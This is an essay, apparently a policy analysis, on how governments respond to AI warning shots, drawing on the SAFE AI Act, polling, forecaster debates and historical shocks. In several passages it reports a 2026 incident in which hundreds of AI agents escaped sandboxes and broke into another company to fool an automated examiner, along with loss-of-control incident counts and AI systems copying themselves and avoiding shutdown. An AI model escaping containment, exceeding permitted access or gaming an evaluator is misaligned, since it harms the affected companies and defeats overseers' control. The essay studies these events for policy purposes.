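The SAFE AI Act addresses the events of July most directly, because it covers models that a company uses only internally. It would also let officials require "meaningful human oversight" of AI research, which could in effect stop a company from handing that research over entirely to AI. Only this bill had a Republican backer.

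The bill's weakness is that most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once. If Congress passed it at the end of June 2027, those measures would take effect at the end of 2028, about 29 months after OpenAI's disclosure. At METR's middle rate, agents' time horizons would grow about 18-fold in the 18 months after passage.

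Congress may not pass it at all. The Democrats, who are more inclined to regulate, won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so the Democrats would need four Republican senators. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

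### What the public wanted

Much of the public has already turned against fast AI development, even without a shock. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37% in 2021. In 2023, most respondents to the AIMS survey supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.

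An AP-NORC poll in September, after the break-in, found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", AP reports. This can't be compared directly with the earlier surveys, because each asked a different question. To measure the effect of the break-in, a pollster would have had to ask similar samples the same question before and after it, say in June and September.

The clearer change is in how much the subject mattered to voters. Lau and colleagues report that in an NBC exit poll in November, AI and data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll figure of 56% and adds that voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Many of those voters may have been thinking of electricity bills rather than agents that escape their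 sandboxes, in which case politicians could satisfy them by regulating only data centres.

The evidence points more towards legislators and the president than public opinion as the obstacle to a law. The public was supportive before the break-in, and the summer of 2026 should have removed public opinion as an obstacle if it had been one, but there was still no law five months after the break-in.

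### How far a disaster would move a sceptic

A worse event might settle the argument. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, put a version of that question to 22 forecasters and AI specialists in a structured debate between people who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity. It published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* and summarised them in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

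The worried participants, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly general forecasters with excellent records, put it at 0.12%. Both sides looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers should change somebody's estimate. The researchers ranked each crux by how much participants could expect their estimates to change once they knew the answer.

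To see how such a ranking works, suppose someone who puts the danger at 10% thinks a certain test has a 20% chance of finding something alarming. An alarming result would raise the estimate to 30%, and a reassuring one would lower it to 5%. The expected movement is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 percentage points. An event that has a 1% chance of happening and would raise the estimate to 60% gives an expected movement of only about one point. A spectacular disaster can therefore be a poor crux, because people who wait for it will probably learn very little.

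Neither side moved much during the debate. One of the best cruxes would be expected to close about 5% of the gap between them, or roughly one percentage point out of 20. A summary posted online gives the sceptics' answers to two cases:

- If a series of escalating AI disasters killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage, their estimate would rise from 0.10% to 0.25%.
- If evaluators found that an AI system could copy itself without help and avoid being shut down, it would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

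The first answer multiplies the odds of catastrophe by about 2.5, so it is less stubborn than it sounds. A worried participant who treated the same disaster as equally strong evidence would go from 20% to about 38%. The two would agree on how strong the evidence was, but their estimates would be further apart in percentage points than before. Five such disasters, each counting as much as the first, would raise the sceptic's estimate only to about 9%.

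The comparison between the two answers is more useful for deciding where to look for warning. A laboratory finding about ability counted for more with these sceptics than a disaster killing 100,000 people. That makes some sense, because a disaster might come from misuse or bad luck, but if a system can survive on its own, people lose one of the main reasons to think they could always switch it off.

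A warning could prompt a strong response even if it barely changed estimates of extinction risk. A government does not have to expect human extinction to regulate something that has just killed 100,000 people. Even a 0.25% chance of losing all eight billion people alive is an expected loss of 20 million. The sceptics were also predicting only their own reactions, in 2023, when AI agents could do very little, and 22 people do not represent the world's officials.

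The gap between the two sides depends heavily on the time span. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted that the sceptics' median chance of AI doing severe harm to humanity within the next thousand years was 30%, against 40% for the worried group. Many sceptics, then, see the serious act as a real possibility but place A far in the future, and an incident persuades them to act only if it leads them to expect A sooner.

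*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the exercise, treats it as a study of the limits of such debates. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analysed arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast, found the same kind of disagreement in public discussion, with the two sides differing mainly over causes and forecasts and much less over morals. Evidence can in principle settle such differences, but only if both sides have agreed that it counts.

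### Arguments about the cause

After July, people who accepted the same facts drew different conclusions. Narayanan and Kapoor, sceptics who had compared AI to electricity, conceded in a new essay that companies had applied basic controls less well than they expected and that agents had become better at exploiting weak environments, according to The Indian Express. They did not conclude that humans were losing control, because the agents were still pursuing tasks that people had given them, people could still intervene, and there was little evidence that the agents had lasting goals of their own.

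Companies need better security if the sandbox was weak, and better alignment if the agents' objectives were badly specified. According to The Indian Express, the case for slowing development becomes much stronger only if AI systems begin to defeat serious attempts to control them. The two sides would argue about whether OpenAI's attempt in July was serious, and a company embarrassed by its security has some reason to stress how capable its agents were.

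Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University in Canada, makes that charge more generally. She told The Indian Express that companies describe their systems as autonomous when the harm is spectacular, and as mere tools when someone could hold them accountable. AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objected to the Finnish and Norwegian declaration for a related reason. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said that society was losing control of the firms, not the technology. He argued that a world agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the United States could already enforce existing law against the companies, including laws on computer intrusion. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reported his criticism.

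Spielkamp is right about speed, and California's lawsuit is the kind of response he wants. But enforcing the law after an intrusion works only if the harm is small enough to survive. The disagreement also doesn't have to block legislation. Narayanan and Kapoor want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and the SAFE AI Act combines that liability with the limits on growth that more worried people want.

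Legislators' limited attention is another problem. The UK's Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, according to the Hindustan Times. That is about 340 a month, too many for a parliament to treat each one as a shock. Legislators stayed interested in the subject in 2026, but another AI story competed with it. From late October, a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and chips that may have reached China took up the hearings in Congress. According to Crowell & Moring, the AI measure Congress seemed most likely to pass before the end of the year was a restriction on chip exports. Leaders of both parties in the House supported it, and drafts had been circulating for months.

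Export controls might be good policy, but they would not have prevented an American company's agents from breaking into another company. This mismatch suggests that legislators respond to a shock by turning to whatever bill is ready.

### What earlier shocks led to

People who expect little from warning shots often cite COVID. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* recalls that biosecurity experts had worried for years about laboratory leaks and about gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more lethal or infectious. Then came a pandemic that, in the experts' view, might have started with such a leak. The book argues that even a remote chance of this should have been enough to ban the riskiest work, which few laboratories do. It reports that, as of August 2025, this work continued largely unrestricted around the world, and the subject had become so political that a ban might be harder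 to achieve than before.

The history can also be read less gloomily, as evidence that a clear cause and an official with the power to act matter more than the size of the shock. In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. These incidents harmed nobody, but their cause was plain and the US government controlled the research funding. Within about four months, it had stopped funding gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS, and the pause lasted until December 2017. COVID killed millions, but its origin remained in dispute, and President Trump did not order a new halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until May 2025. Many virologists also think such research helps people prepare for natural pandemics, so they see the absence of a ban as a reasonable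 decision, not a missed warning.

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania fits that pattern. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a similar reactor, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. Engineers at the company that made both reactors urged it to send operators clearer instructions, but it had not done so when the same sequence began at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979 and melted part of the core. The industry wasted 18 months of warning, much as OpenAI wasted the weeks after May.

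After the accident people moved much faster. Within weeks, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required changes at similar reactors, and most of these shut down temporarily while their owners made the changes. It then issued no new operating licences for about a year. A presidential commission reported in seven months, and by the end of 1979 the industry had set up its own body to inspect plants and compare their safety. New rules on training, control rooms and emergency plans followed in 1980.

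The regulator could move so quickly because it already existed, knew every reactor in the country and could shut any of them down. No American agency had comparable powers over AI in July 2026. The reforms also applied only in the United States, and seven years later the worst nuclear accident in history happened at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union. An AI law in one country would likewise not apply in others.

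| Warning | Who acted | Time to first binding step |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory lapses, 2014 | US government, as funder | About 4 months |
| COVID, 2020 | US president, on research funding | About 5 years |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Nuclear regulator | Weeks |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Transport security regulator | 20 days |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | Congress | None after 136 days |

The fourth case is the most similar to AI. In May 2021 criminals broke into the billing systems of the Colonial Pipeline company. The company shut its pipeline, and drivers queued for petrol across the south-eastern United States. Five days after the shutdown, President Biden signed an order on government cybersecurity. The Transportation Security Administration, which already had authority over pipelines, soon ordered their operators to report cyberattacks. The queues helped prompt this quick response,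 and the Hugging Face break-in caused nothing like them. But the first order was also quick because officials had been preparing it since an earlier attack on the software company SolarWinds and had already written most of it.

A shock can also produce fast action in the wrong direction. The Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 frightened Americans, and within ten months Congress had created NASA and started a space race. If the next AI incident happens in China, or if Americans hear about it mainly as a sign of Chinese strength, the easiest response will be to speed up AI development. Trump already argues that regulation threatens American leadership in AI.

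### Agreeing the response beforehand

If legislators adopt whatever proposals are ready, people who want a particular response should prepare it in advance. Several writers on AI risk have also suggested asking decision-makers, especially sceptical ones, to say now what they would do if a specified event happened. Someone who has agreed in advance that an event would justify a halt finds it harder to explain the event away later. If a decision-maker says that no likely event would change their mind, that is also useful to know, because there is then no point in waiting for an event to persuade them.

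An agreement of this kind needs an event that outsiders can recognise, a person or body with the power to declare that it has happened, and an action that starts automatically or at least quickly. The FRI method of scoring cruxes could help choose the events. Officials could state in advance how likely each event is and how much it would change their view, then discard those that would not change it.

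The accord gives a rough idea of how much time companies could save by agreeing terms and a timetable in advance. They signed it 70 days after OpenAI's disclosure, took another 65 days to set dates, and then allowed 28 days to hire auditors. If they had agreed the terms and timetable before July, R would have fallen from 163 days to 28. However, a company with only a month to find a competent auditor might choose the cheapest one.

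Parts of such a system are appearing. The Finnish and Norwegian declaration calls for an institution that would convene states when AI systems cross agreed thresholds. Lau and colleagues report that the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a new cross-party group in the House, intends to act as a rapid-response body that works out the causes of an incident and informs Congress, though it has no power to stop a training run.

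Advance agreements fail if they describe the wrong event. Before July, hardly anyone would have listed "700 agents attack a company to fool an automated examiner". A trigger works better if it depends on what happened and not on why, such as an agent entering an outside computer system without permission. That trigger would have covered the break-in and postponed the argument about its cause. The first response could be a temporary halt for the developer concerned during the investigation. OpenAI published a full report 36 days after its first notice, so a halt of about six weeks would have been enough in that case. A longer-term remedy could then depend on what the investigators found.

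Agreed triggers also have drawbacks. Companies may treat anything below a trigger as permitted, and the signs of May 2026 would have fallen below many triggers. A developer that must stop whenever it reports a certain event has a reason not to look for that event, so the rule needs inspectors or penalties for concealment. Unless a law backs it, a promise to respond can also lapse, as Anthropic's pledge to pause did.

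Even with a law in place, an official would have to decide to act on a warning. The emergency halts in the SAFE AI Act would be the fastest binding response that Congress has considered, but the bill would leave that decision to the Commerce Secretary, who serves a president opposed to slowing AI development.
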